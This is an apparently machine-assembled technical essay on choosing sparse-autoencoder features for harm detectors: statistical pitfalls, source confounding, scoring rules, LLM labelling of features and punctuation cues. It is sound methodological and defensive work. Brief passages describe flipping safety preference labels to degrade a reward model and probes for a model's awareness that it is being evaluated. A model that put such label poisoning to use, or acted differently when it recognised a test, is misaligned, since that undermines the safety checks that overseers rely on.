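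Testing the selected features on new texts also helps. If the 500 lucky features each fired on five new texts, only about 16 would have a perfect PPV again. The new texts must not include copies of the old ones, because a feature that fires on five versions of the same prompt has had only one independent success. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem for its classifier by grouping exact and near duplicates before splitting the data and keeping all variants of a prompt on the same side of the split.

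Ravuru and Srivastava keep a pattern only if it matches at least five texts and has an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They also apply Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. They then correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank i at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × i/m. Accepting every result up to that rank keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to about 5%. Patterns that pass must be significant again on the 30% of the data that the team set aside.

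With this correction, a feature that fires on only five texts has almost no chance of being accepted. Its smallest possible p-value in a balanced set is 1/32, or 0.031. To pass among 16,384 tests with that p-value, at least 10,240 features would need p-values of 1/32 or less.

Even a result that passes all these checks can be imprecise. Ravuru and Srivastava's pattern for phrases such as "not enough" and "too much" had a precision of 1.00 for negative film reviews, but it matched only 0.8% of them, or about six in the validation set. Six successes out of six give an interval from 61% to 100%, so the true precision could be well below 1.00.

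### When the source of a text explains the association

Correcting for multiple tests removes associations that arise by chance, but many spurious associations are real properties of the data. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from a study of whether language models notice clinical hazards in patients' messages. The positive class is "hazard" rather than "harmful", but the statistics are the same.

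A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians labeled every case. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, then compared each feature's average activation on cases with and without a hazard. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 3,695 features were significantly associated with hazards.

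Luck cannot account for most of these features, since the correction should admit only about 185 false discoveries among them. But hazards were far more common in one source than in the other:

| Source | Hazard | No hazard | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written cases | 132 | 68 | 66% |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 | 6% |
| Both | 144 | 256 | 36% |

A hypothetical feature that responds only to the style of the physician-written cases would fire on all 200 of them and on none of the real messages. Based on the counts in the table, its PPV would be 66% and its sensitivity 92%, since 132 of the 144 hazards are in the physician-written set. Its pooled lift would be 1.8 and its pooled odds ratio 30, and the result would easily remain significant after correction for 16,384 tests.

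Within the physician-written cases, however, the feature's PPV equals the prevalence, so its lift is exactly 1. It never fires on the real messages, so its PPV there is undefined and it would miss all 12 hazards. If it occasionally fired on real messages that resembled the physician's style, regardless of hazard, its expected lift there would also be 1.

Collecting more cases from the same two sources would only make the misleading figure more precise. With 200 firings, the 95% interval for the feature's PPV runs from 59% to 72%. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, it would run from 64% to 68%.

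Putting a realistic prevalence into the PPV formula would not help either. The feature's pooled false-positive rate is 68/256, or 27%. With this rate, a sensitivity of 92% and the 6% prevalence of the real messages, the formula predicts a PPV of 18%, a lift of 3, but the feature never fires on those messages. The formula fails because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. As *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* points out, this holds only if the condition being tested for is the sole influence on the test result. Here, the source also influences the result.

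Basu and colleagues separate the results for the models' own answers by source, but they pool all 400 cases in their SAE and linear-probe results. We therefore can't tell how many of the 3,695 SAE features respond to hazards and how many respond to the way a physician writes an invented case.

The linear probe's pooled result limits how poorly it could have performed within each source. Its best AUC was 0.982, while recognizing the source and otherwise guessing would give only 0.83. AUC is the share of pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case that are ranked correctly, and there are 36,864 such pairs here. If Basu and colleagues calculated it over all 400 predictions at once, the probe ranked about 680 pairs wrongly. The AUC within a source would still be about 0.92 if all those errors were between physician-written cases, or about 0.70 if they were all between real messages. The probe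 must therefore have learned something about hazards, but its performance on real messages could be much worse than the pooled AUC suggests. We can't do a similar calculation from the count of significant features.

In actual features, too, a good pooled score can depend on the choice of sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* examines the 50 SAE features with the largest weights in a classifier of malicious prompts. The paper retrains the classifier with each dataset left out in turn, and counts a feature as a shortcut if it loses at least half of its weight in any of these runs. Fourteen of the 50 features were shortcuts by this definition. Six of the fourteen had fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so their pooled likelihood ratios would not have identified them as shortcuts. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

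The pooled ratio was still somewhat informative. Of the 29 features with a ratio of at least 1.5, six were shortcuts (21%), compared with eight of the 21 with a lower ratio (38%). These numbers depend on the cutoff used to define a shortcut, and stricter or looser cutoffs would class between 14% and 56% of the 50 features as shortcuts. A feature's weight can also fall because a similar feature replaces it, so a large drop is a reason to examine the feature rather than proof that it is spurious.

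### Reporting PPV by source

To find out whether an association holds within sources, a developer needs four counts for each feature in each source:

- a, the harmful texts on which it fires
- b, the harmless texts on which it fires
- c, the harmful texts on which it does not fire
- d, the harmless texts on which it does not fire

Here c is a count, not the specificity. For a source with n texts, the PPV is a / (a + b), the prevalence is (a + c) / n, and the odds ratio is ad / (bc).

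The PPV also needs a confidence interval, because a feature may fire only a few times in some sources. The simplest textbook interval has zero width when all firings are on harmful texts, which would make five successes out of five look conclusive. The Wilson interval, which Basu and colleagues use for their own proportions, avoids this. For k successes in m trials, it is

(k + z²/2) / (m + z²) ± z / (m + z²) × √(k(m − k)/m + z²/4)

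where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a PPV, k is a and m is a + b.

Basu and colleagues' results for Qwen's own answers can serve as a worked example, because they include these counts for each source. The team classed an answer as detecting a hazard if it contained certain phrases, such as advice to call an ambulance. Treating each detection as a firing gives the following report:

| Source | Firings | PPV (95% interval) | Prevalence | Lift | Odds ratio |
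|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written cases | 84 | 74% (64–82%) | 66% | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| Real messages | 21 | 14% (5–35%) | 6% | 2.38 | 3.15 |
| Both | 105 | 62% (52–71%) | 36% | 1.72 | 4.44 |

The pooled PPV of 62% describes neither source well. It is close to the PPV for the physician-written cases because 84 of the 105 detections come from them. On real messages, about six in seven detections are false alarms. In each source, the interval for the PPV includes the prevalence, so neither source alone gives strong evidence that a detection is informative. The pooled interval lies far above the pooled prevalence, which makes the evidence look much stronger.

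Sensitivity and specificity also differ between the sources. Qwen detected 47% of the hazards in the physician-written cases and 25% of those in the real messages. Its specificity was 68% on the physician-written cases and 90% on the real messages. An estimate from one source therefore may not hold for the other, even with the same model and instructions.

The clearest sign of confounding is that the pooled odds ratio, 4.44, is higher than the odds ratio in either source. Part of it reflects the fact that the physician-written cases contain both more hazards and more detections. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio removes this part by making comparisons only within sources and then combining them:

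OR = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

Each sum runs over the sources. For Qwen's answers, the calculation is

(62 × 46/200 + 3 × 170/200) / (22 × 70/200 + 18 × 9/200) = 16.81 / 8.51 = 1.98

The 95% interval, by the usual formula for this estimate, is 1.1 to 3.5. An association remains after the adjustment, but it is less than half as strong as in the pooled data. The combined value is a reasonable summary here because the two sources' odds ratios are compatible, given how few hazards the real messages contain. If a feature were associated with harm in one source and with harmlessness in another, the average would hide the disagreement, so a report should always include the separate results.

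A source that contains only one class, like most of the benchmarks that David and Fomin used, adds nothing to either sum because two of its four counts are zero. A developer whose harmful texts all come from AdvBench and whose harmless texts all come from Alpaca therefore can't calculate a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio without a source that contains both classes.

Separating the sources does not remove differences in form within a source. If the benchmark is treated as the source, the safety part of RewardBench 2 has only one source, so the odds ratio for digits would stay at 2.38. A developer could instead group the responses by length and calculate the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio across those groups, to see whether digits still predict rejection among responses of similar length. However, length may be partly a result of complying, as in Anthropic's preference data, and adjusting for it could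 then remove some of the real difference along with the difference in form.

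## Selecting features without letting in mere cues

After measuring how each feature relates to harm, most teams rank the features by a score and keep the top ones, and some then use a language model to discard any that seem irrelevant. Structural features can get through both steps. A feature for final full stops can fire on every harmful text, while a feature for explosives fires only on those about explosives, and most scores favor the one that fires on more texts.

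### Scoring rules

The simplest score is the difference in mean activation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use it to find features that should guide a model's safety training:

Δ = |mean activation on safe responses − mean activation on unsafe responses|

The method keeps the features with the largest Δ in each layer. Δ is not corrected for scale, so a feature whose values reach the forties can outrank one whose values stay below ten, even if the first separates the classes poorly.

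Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that this kind of selection can recover the safety-relevant directions almost exactly, given a good enough SAE. The proof assumes that features unrelated to safety have the same average in safe and unsafe responses. If punctuation differs between the two, punctuation features violate that assumption, and the method selects them as safety features.

Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing the difference by a typical spread within the classes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take each feature's maximum over a text and compute

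d = (m₁ − m₀) / s, with s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

where m, s and n with a subscript are the mean, standard deviation and number of texts in each class. NExT-Guard's score, described earlier as both a selection rule and a weight, divides by the sum of the standard deviations instead:

score = (m₁ − m₀) / (s₁ + s₀)

Fang and colleagues chose this denominator to penalize features that occasionally fire very strongly and are otherwise inactive. In practice it changes the ranking little, because for classes of equal size the score always lies between 0.50 and 0.71 times Cohen's d. Two features can therefore swap ranks only if their values of d are already fairly close.

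Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, search for safety features in a reward model. They add up each feature's activations on the last token of every sentence, once for the responses that raters chose (h⁺) and once for those they rejected (h⁻), and rank features by the size of

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. But h⁺ and h⁻ are totals, so they grow with the number of sentences. If the rejected responses had twice as many sentences as the chosen ones, a feature that fired equally at every full stop could score as low as −0.33. For comparison, the top-ranked feature in the study scored 0.59.

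Regression with a sparsity penalty evaluates all features together. It chooses a weight wⱼ for each feature, and a constant b, to minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·vᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here vᵢ lists the pooled feature values for text i, and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. The first sum shrinks as the classifier gets better at separating the classes, and the second grows with the absolute size of the weights. Most weights end up at exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights form the set.

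This method avoids selecting ten near-copies of one feature, but it favors a cue that all the harmful texts share. Suppose the harmful texts fall into five equal groups, each with its own harm feature, and every feature has the value 1 when it fires. Raising the score of every harmful text by 2 requires a weight of 2 on each of the five harm features, for a total penalty of 10λ. The shared cue gives the same increase with a penalty of only 2λ. Its errors on harmless texts count against it, but if these are rare, the regression will select the cue over the harm features.

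### Why a universal cue outranks a harm feature

The following invented example has 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Twenty of the harmful texts are about explosives.

| Feature | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Difference in means | Cohen's d | NExT-Guard score | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop at the end | 4 on all 100 | 4 on 20, 0 on 80 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Explosives | 8 on 20, 0 on 80 | 0 on all 100 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 100% |
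| Distance from the start | Mean 44, standard deviation 10 | Mean 40, standard deviation 10 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |

The difference in means ranks the distance feature first only because its values are large. Cohen's d and the NExT-Guard score rank it last, but they rank the full-stop feature far above the explosives feature, which never fires on a harmless text.

The size of this disadvantage follows from the formula. If a feature fires with constant strength on a share q of the harmful texts and never on harmless ones, its NExT-Guard score is √(q / (1 − q)), however strongly it fires. A perfect feature therefore scores 0.5 for a kind of harm that makes up 20% of the harmful texts, and 0.23 for one that makes up 5%. A cue that fires on every harmful text and on a share r of the harmless ones scores √((1 − r) / r). A full-stop feature that fires on every harmful text and 80% of the harmless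 ones would also score 0.5, the same as the perfect explosives feature.

The log-odds score that Li and colleagues use is less vulnerable because it favors rare features that never fire on harmless prompts, though some of these will have missed the harmless prompts only by chance. With a small enough stabilizing constant, the explosives feature would rank above the full-stop feature as soon as one harmful text lacked a full stop.

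Trying several scores on the same data does not reveal the problem, because a real difference in punctuation would raise all of them. Fang and colleagues report that F1, Pearson correlation and mutual information rank features much as their own score does, and take this as a sign of robustness. The agreement shows that the choice of formula matters little for these data, but some of it is built into the formulas, since Pearson correlation with the label always gives the same order as Cohen's d. In the example, F1 also ranks the full stop higher, by 0.91 to 0.33.

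A cue that ranks highly can also corrupt later steps. In a variant of NExT-Guard, Fang and colleagues label a token in an unsafe text as unsafe if any of the three features with the best F1 fires on it, then train a token classifier on these labels. If one of the three features tracked full stops, every full stop in an unsafe text would become a training example of harmful content.

### Evidence that NExT-Guard selects specific concepts

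Fang and colleagues claim that their score tends to select features for specific unsafe concepts rather than generic keyword triggers. As evidence, they used each feature as a detector for one of four categories in the Aegis2.0 safety benchmark (violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning) and plotted its precision against its recall. Features with higher scores tended to do better on both.

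The plot shows that the score predicts how well a feature separates the labeled texts, which is close to what the formula measures. The plot doesn't distinguish concepts from keywords, because a feature for the word "kill" could also have high precision and recall for violence. Distinguishing them would require texts that express the same harm without the usual words.

The timing of NExT-Guard's interventions is better evidence against reliance on structural features. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, and NExT-Guard tended to trigger near the first marked token, while two detectors trained on token-level labels tended to trigger earlier. If full stops had dominated NExT-Guard's score, it would often have triggered at the end of the first sentence, whether or not anything harmful had appeared. But the team chose responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate,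 and obvious keywords are probably common in such responses. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reliance on punctuation than against reliance on keywords.

The team also formatted its texts without special chat tokens and ignored the remaining template text. This kept template features from scoring highly, but features for punctuation and digits inside the messages still could.

### Why an SAE may keep a cue and lose the content

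All these rules assume that the SAE has usable features for the harm in question. A theorem by Ma and colleagues gives one reason why it might represent a cue better than the content that accompanies it. They studied reasoning rather than harm, but the mathematics does not depend on the subject. They model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with strength a. The term g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, with strength b, and is spread over k − 1 other directions, v₂ to vₖ. All k directions are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others). The varying content is Gaussian and spread evenly over its directions, with an average squared length of 1 before scaling by b. Each of its coordinates in h therefore has a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks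 as k grows.

Ma and colleagues then give the SAE a perfect dictionary, whose columns W are exactly these k directions. Without a sparsity penalty, it could rebuild h with no error. With one, the feature values z are those that minimize

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets the price of using features. Because the directions are orthonormal, this splits into k separate problems with the same solution: reduce the size of each coordinate by λ/2, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that to begin with.

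The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2 as long as a is larger than λ/2, no matter how large k is. A content coordinate also has to exceed λ/2, but its typical size shrinks as k grows while the threshold stays the same. Measured in standard deviations of a content coordinate, the threshold is

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The theorem states that the expected energy recovered from the content is at most

b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u

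Since u² equals (k − 1)λ² / (4b²), the recovered energy falls exponentially in (k − 1)λ². For example, let the cue and the content start with equal energy (a = b = 1), and let λ be 0.5:

| Directions over which the content is spread | Energy kept from the cue | Energy kept from the content |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56% | At most 29% |
| 100 | 56% | At most 1.4% |
| 400 | 56% | At most 0.00006% |

We can conclude less about trained SAEs. The Gaussian assumption means that every text uses all the content directions a little. If each harmful text's content instead lay along one direction, such as explosives or poison, that coordinate would have size b and survive as easily as the cue. This is probably closer to the truth for common kinds of harm, since SAEs contain features for them. These features are then hard to select because each fires on only a small share of the harmful texts.

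Any pattern with a stable direction would survive, including harmful intent if the model represents it that way, so the theorem also doesn't imply that whatever survives is superficial. Calling v₁ a "cue" is an interpretation. A trained SAE also has to learn its dictionary, which usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. It computes feature values with a quick encoding step instead of solving the minimization.

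Ma and colleagues prove an analogous theorem for SAEs that keep only the largest activations. They use the theorem to motivate their experiments, in which 45% to 90% of the 100 top-ranked features responded to a few tokens inserted into text that contained no reasoning. Those experiments are stronger evidence about real features than the theorem is.

### Filtering features by meaning

A score can't distinguish a cue from a concept, so several teams use a language model to judge what each feature responds to. Their filters differ mainly in what information the model receives.

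| Filter | What the language model reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aswal and Hudelot | The 100 tokens on which the feature fires most strongly | A label of "junk" or "rich" |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | The feature's published label on Neuronpedia | A yes-or-no judgment of safety relevance |
| Shi and colleagues | Tokens, activation values and the surrounding text | A safety rating from 1 to 5, with only features rated 5 kept |
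| Weng and colleagues | A written explanation of the feature, used to predict where it fires in a set of texts | A score for the explanation's accuracy |

Features that fire on commas, or on the word "here" in a fixed opening phrase, are recognizable from a list of the tokens they fire on alone. Aswal and Hudelot found that their active features formed two clusters based on the tokens' variety, average length and share of common function words. These clusters largely matched GPT-4.1's labels of "junk" and "rich" for the features.

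But "rich" means only that a feature has topical content. The team extracted its features from harmful prompts alone, without testing whether their topics were also common in harmless ones. That may partly explain why blocking on any rich feature stopped most harmless prompts.

Judging features by their top tokens can also discard useful ones. Language models often gather information about a sentence at its final token, which is usually punctuation. Shi and colleagues read features at that position for this reason, and their method worked better with an SAE trained on those tokens than with one trained on all tokens. A feature that fires on the full stop after a threat, but not after other sentences, may carry information about the threat. Its top tokens would all be full stops, so a filter based only on them would probably discard it.

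Rare features can be lost even earlier. Aswal and Hudelot first removed every feature whose mean activation was 0.005 or less, which left 473 of 8,192. A feature for nerve agents that had an activation of 10 on three tokens in every 10,000 and zero on the rest would have a mean of 0.003, so this step would remove it before any model judged its meaning.

Showing the judge the surrounding text should prevent some of these mistakes. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human annotators rate 500 random features using the same examples. The ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. GPT-4o and the annotators could still both misjudge a feature, because the examples show where it activates but not the similar texts where it doesn't.

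Some published features have labels that fit poorly with their scores. The top-ranked feature, 1472, scored 0.59, which suggests it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. This positive score places it among the features for safe behavior, but GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Conversely, the team lists feature 11702 as a sign of unsafe behavior, but its label describes avoiding harmful content and promoting respect.

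Both features may respond to discussion of harm in general, in which case their labels are too narrow. They passed the filter because it rates relevance to safety and does not check whether the label agrees with the direction of the score. A developer can add that check with almost no extra work.

As a group, the 32 selected features carried information about safety. Shi and colleagues used them to choose 5% of the training pairs, then reversed the preference labels on those pairs. A one-billion-parameter reward model trained on the altered data scored 71.8 on safety, down from 92.3, and its chat score did not fall. Reversing the labels on a random 5% instead gave a safety score of 92.8. The team did not repeat the experiment without the rating step, so we can't tell how much that step contributed.

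A filter that uses only published labels takes less work, but errors in the labels carry over into the selection. Wang, Ma and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B judge whether each Neuronpedia label related to safety. They acknowledge that automatic labels tend to have high recall but poor precision, so a feature usually fires on only some of the texts that fit its label.

Their definition of safety is also broad. The features they call safety-relevant include "Legal considerations and regulations" and "Data privacy and user consent", topics that are common in harmless text. Another, "Moral judgments and ethical considerations", comes from layer 1, where features mostly respond to individual words, so it may respond to a few words such as "wrong" rather than to moral judgment.

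Weng and colleagues test feature labels by having one language model write an explanation of a feature and another use it to predict where the feature will fire. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If a full-stop feature were labelled "violent threats", the predictions would fall on the wrong tokens and the correlation would be low.

The scores depend heavily on which model writes the explanations. Weng and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.2 as a sign of interpretability, and 80% of DeepSeek-R1's explanations passed this threshold, compared with 43% of QwQ-32B's. A low score may therefore reflect a poor explanation of a good feature. The threshold is also lenient, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in activations.

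The team usually divided each text into eight segments and had the model predict only which segments would activate the feature. This cut computation by about 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from token-by-token predictions. But segment-level predictions lose the detail that matters most for structural features. If a slur and the full stop after it are in the same segment, a feature for either one produces the same result.

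An accurate explanation doesn't show that a feature is about harm, because "fires on full stops" would predict a full-stop feature's activations very well. The test can also miss a cue that always occurs with the topic. Weng and colleagues examined three features associated with pornographic websites and concluded that one responded to the meaning of the address and the other two to its syntax, such as the structure of the domain name. All three had explanation scores above 0.4, so the score alone would not have separated them.

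### Selecting with contrast texts alike in form

A better comparison removes many cues before any model has to judge them. In *Predictive Prompt Analysis*, Lee, Kang and Yoo (2025) looked for features for a particular code structure, such as an exception handler. They wrote one prompt that asked for an example of the structure and a second that was identical except that it did not name the structure. Both prompts ended with the same few lines of code, and they compared activations only on those lines. Features for Python code or for the word "write" were active in both and largely canceled out.

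The five features with the largest difference then predicted how often a model would produce the structure under different instructions. In the best of the four layers tested, the average correlation with the actual frequency was 0.918. The result may not carry over fully to harm, which is harder to define than code structures. However, the design does not depend on the subject.

Safe-SAIL's pairs apply the same idea to safety. Weng and colleagues keep a feature if its precision for a concept is above 75% and its recall is above 20%. With unmatched texts, the full-stop feature in the invented example would pass both thresholds, with 83% precision and 100% recall. If every rewritten text kept its original punctuation, the feature would fire on both members of each pair, and its precision would fall to 50%. The thresholds therefore exclude this feature only if the pairs are matched for punctuation.

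The pairs isolate the mention of a concept, which can be harmless. In one pair, the original describes a shooting game in which terrorists have occupied a military camp, and the rewrite replaces them with "enemy forces". A feature that fires only on the original detects terrorism as a topic, even though the text is harmless.

Developers can combine the useful parts of these methods as follows:

1. Write a harmless counterpart for each harmful text, with the same topic and as nearly as possible the same length, grammar, punctuation, digits and layout. A request to poison a dog could be paired with a request to protect a dog from poison. Then run the surface classifier described earlier, keeping both texts of a pair on the same side of every split. If it can still separate the classes, revise the pairs.
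2. Use a middle or late layer. Fang and colleagues gained about 20 points of F1 by moving from layer 9 to layer 18, and Ma and colleagues found that features in middle layers depended least on a few specific tokens.
3. For each feature, count the pairs in which it fires only on the harmful text, subtract those in which it fires only on the harmless one, and divide by the number of pairs. The subtraction matters because a feature that fires at random on half of all texts will fire on only the harmful member of a quarter of the pairs.
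4. Calculate this score separately for each kind of harm and keep the best few features for each, after correcting for the number of features tested. This prevents one broad feature from crowding out several specific ones.
5. Have a language model label the selected features from texts on which they fire and similar texts on which they do not. Test each label by predicting activations token by token on new texts, and check that it agrees with the direction of the score.
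6. Set aside features with doubtful or purely structural labels for closer examination instead of deleting them, since some may carry meaning at a punctuation mark.

In the invented example, matched pairs would reduce the full-stop feature's score to 0, because each harmless text would end the same way as its harmful counterpart. The distance feature would also score 0. If the explosives feature fired only on the harmful texts about explosives, it would score 0.2 over all pairs and 1 on the 20 pairs about explosives. If it also fired on the harmless texts about explosives, it would score 0, and the developer would know that it detects the topic rather than the harm.

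Matching can introduce a new cue if people wrote the harmful texts and a language model wrote all the harmless ones. Features for machine-written style would then distinguish the harmful texts from the harmless ones. Having the same model paraphrase the harmful texts would reduce this difference, although some models will refuse. For pairs written by hand, the same people should write both halves.

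## Examining punctuation and number features

Many of the features set aside for closer examination will have labels such as "full stops" or "numbers". Some will have scored well only because the classes differ in form, while others will carry information that a detector needs.

### A full-stop feature and a number feature

The two clearest cases come from tasks unrelated to harm, but a harm detector can fail in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 binary classification tasks, mostly on activations from Gemma 2 9B. They measured each SAE feature only at the last token of a text, and for each task they looked for the single feature that best separated the classes.

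A single feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, and it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team counted the final tokens and found that more of the AI texts ended in a full stop and more of the human texts ended in a space. A trailing space has little to do with who wrote a text and probably comes from how the text was stored.

For a cue that is either present or absent, the AUC follows from how often it occurs in each class:

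AUC = (1 + s − r) / 2

Here s and r are the shares of AI and human texts that have the cue. If the feature were either on or off for each text, an AUC of 0.82 would mean a gap of 64 percentage points, such as 80% of the AI texts and 16% of the human ones. A developer can calculate the cue's AUC from the final characters without running a model. If it matches the feature's AUC, the feature probably adds nothing beyond a count of full stops.

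Simpler methods also exposed this flaw. The team ran an ordinary logistic regression, trained directly on the activations, over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, and most of the tokens it scored highest were punctuation. The SAE feature's automatic label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", was misleading because a developer who trusted it would have searched the texts for numbers instead of looking at how they ended.

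Another task was to identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.782 and was labeled "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations or identifiers". Kantamneni and colleagues list it as potentially spurious because numbers don't define those years. Unlike with the full stops, they did not trace the feature's performance back to the headlines.

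The label may also be wrong. The team read only the last token, so to reach its AUC, a feature that was either on or off would have to fire there in a share of headlines 56 percentage points higher in one class than in the other, and few headlines end in a number. The AUC also doesn't show which class the feature fires on. In a task about recognizing men among historical figures, the best feature responded to references to women, and the classifier gave it a negative weight.

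A feature that ranks first on several unrelated tasks is especially suspect. One feature labeled as mathematical or programming notation had an AUC of at least 0.988 on three tasks about news topics and one about recognizing short texts. The team attributes all four results to text length.

### Digits, apostrophes and missing evidence

Similar features appeared in work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In an exploratory analysis of Gemma 3 1B, they looked for SAE features whose directions resembled the probe's. Features on the "test" side decoded to digits and capital letters.

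Decoding a feature in this way seems to mean listing the vocabulary entries that best match its direction. The list doesn't show where the feature fires, and for one feature it contained only entries the model never uses. The features also resembled the probe only weakly, with cosine similarities of at most 0.20 (1 means the same direction), so digits can explain only a small part of what the probe had learned.

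The more useful result comes from prompts that vary format and purpose separately. Each prompt was either a test or a real request, written in either a benchmark format or a casual style. The real requests came in two versions for each format, so some cells below have two averages.

| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Test, casual format | 44.6 | 0.04 |
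| Real use, benchmark format | 1.0 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
| Real use, casual format | 46.6 and 13.8 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

The table shows that feature 547 tracks casual format. It stays below 3 on all prompts in benchmark format and above 13 on all casual prompts, whether they are tests or real requests. But over all prompts it averages 23.1 on tests and 15.9 on real requests, so a ranking by difference in means would select it as a sign of testing.

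Feature 15800 separates tests from real requests, but only in benchmark format. It barely activates on casual tests. A developer who had only benchmark-style prompts would have concluded that it responds to tests in general.

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used SAE features to choose 100 examples for training a model to follow instructions. They scored features by how often, strongly and steadily they fire in a dataset, without comparing it with other text. The top-ranked feature is labeled "possessive 's", the second "numbers after quotes", and the fourth "quotation marks followed by numbers". The third has no label.

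Neuronpedia had no record of the texts on which three of these four features fire, so there was no way to check their labels. The fourth, "numbers after quotes", activated most strongly on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which fits the label poorly. A developer should treat a feature that has no activation records as unlabeled and collect new examples.

The same ten features ranked highest, in the same order, for Alpaca and for UltraChat, a large collection of conversations. Swift and Psounis suggest that some features may be important for following instructions in general. But features for apostrophes and quotation marks would probably rank high in almost any English text, and only a comparison with ordinary text could distinguish the two explanations.

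### How punctuation can carry content

A model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into each activation, so the activation at a full stop can carry a summary of the sentence before it. The activation at the marker that ends a user's turn can even carry a summary of the entire message.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model relies on such summaries. They found a direction in the activations that represents whether a text is positive or negative, then removed it while a model classified film reviews. Removing it at every token eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%, even though commas have no sentiment of their own.

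Punctuation carries more content in some models than in others. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set some of the activations in one layer to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, zeroing the activations at full stops and question marks ruined the answers, while keeping only those activations preserved them. The same was true of one of the 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in a Gemma model.

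Part of the effect in GPT-2 may come from the question mark's position, since it ends the prompt and a model normally produces its answer from the last token. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by replacing the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asking whether Ben is purple. In the fourth layer of the DeepSeek model, the answers reflected "Ben is purple" about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% in most other layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

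*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words made several models less accurate on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and on BABILong, a test of memory over long texts. This is weaker evidence for stored summaries, because deletion also removes the boundaries between sentences and produces text unlike the models' usual input.

This work shows that content can be present at a punctuation mark, but none of it examined SAE features for harm. A developer still has to test whether a particular feature responds to that content.

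Labels are little help because many features can have nearly the same label. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least seven features under "Punctuations" whose labels all describe the ends or boundaries of sentences. These features probably differ in the kind of sentence or boundary they respond to, since an SAE would gain little from seven features that fired identically, but the labels mostly omit these differences.

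### When numbers and sentence form matter

Numbers are part of the meaning of many harmful requests. Questions about taking two tablets and taking ninety can be identical except for the number. An age can turn a sexual request into one about a child, and the quantity of a chemical can distinguish a school experiment from preparation for an attack. However, most numbers in ordinary text are dates, prices, page numbers or list items, and a feature that fires on all of these is a poor indicator of danger.

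A feature can also fire on digits because they belong to a topic. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest tokens include digits, "matrix", "rows" and "theta", and interprets it as representing structured mathematics. A list containing only digits would have given no reason to prefer that interpretation to "numbers". Developers should read the whole list of tokens before deciding what a digit feature represents.

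Formatting can be a legitimate signal too. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on academic peer reviews. One feature, which responds to a closing bracket followed by a full stop, fired on 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI ones. Another, which responds to double colons after bold headings, fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people.

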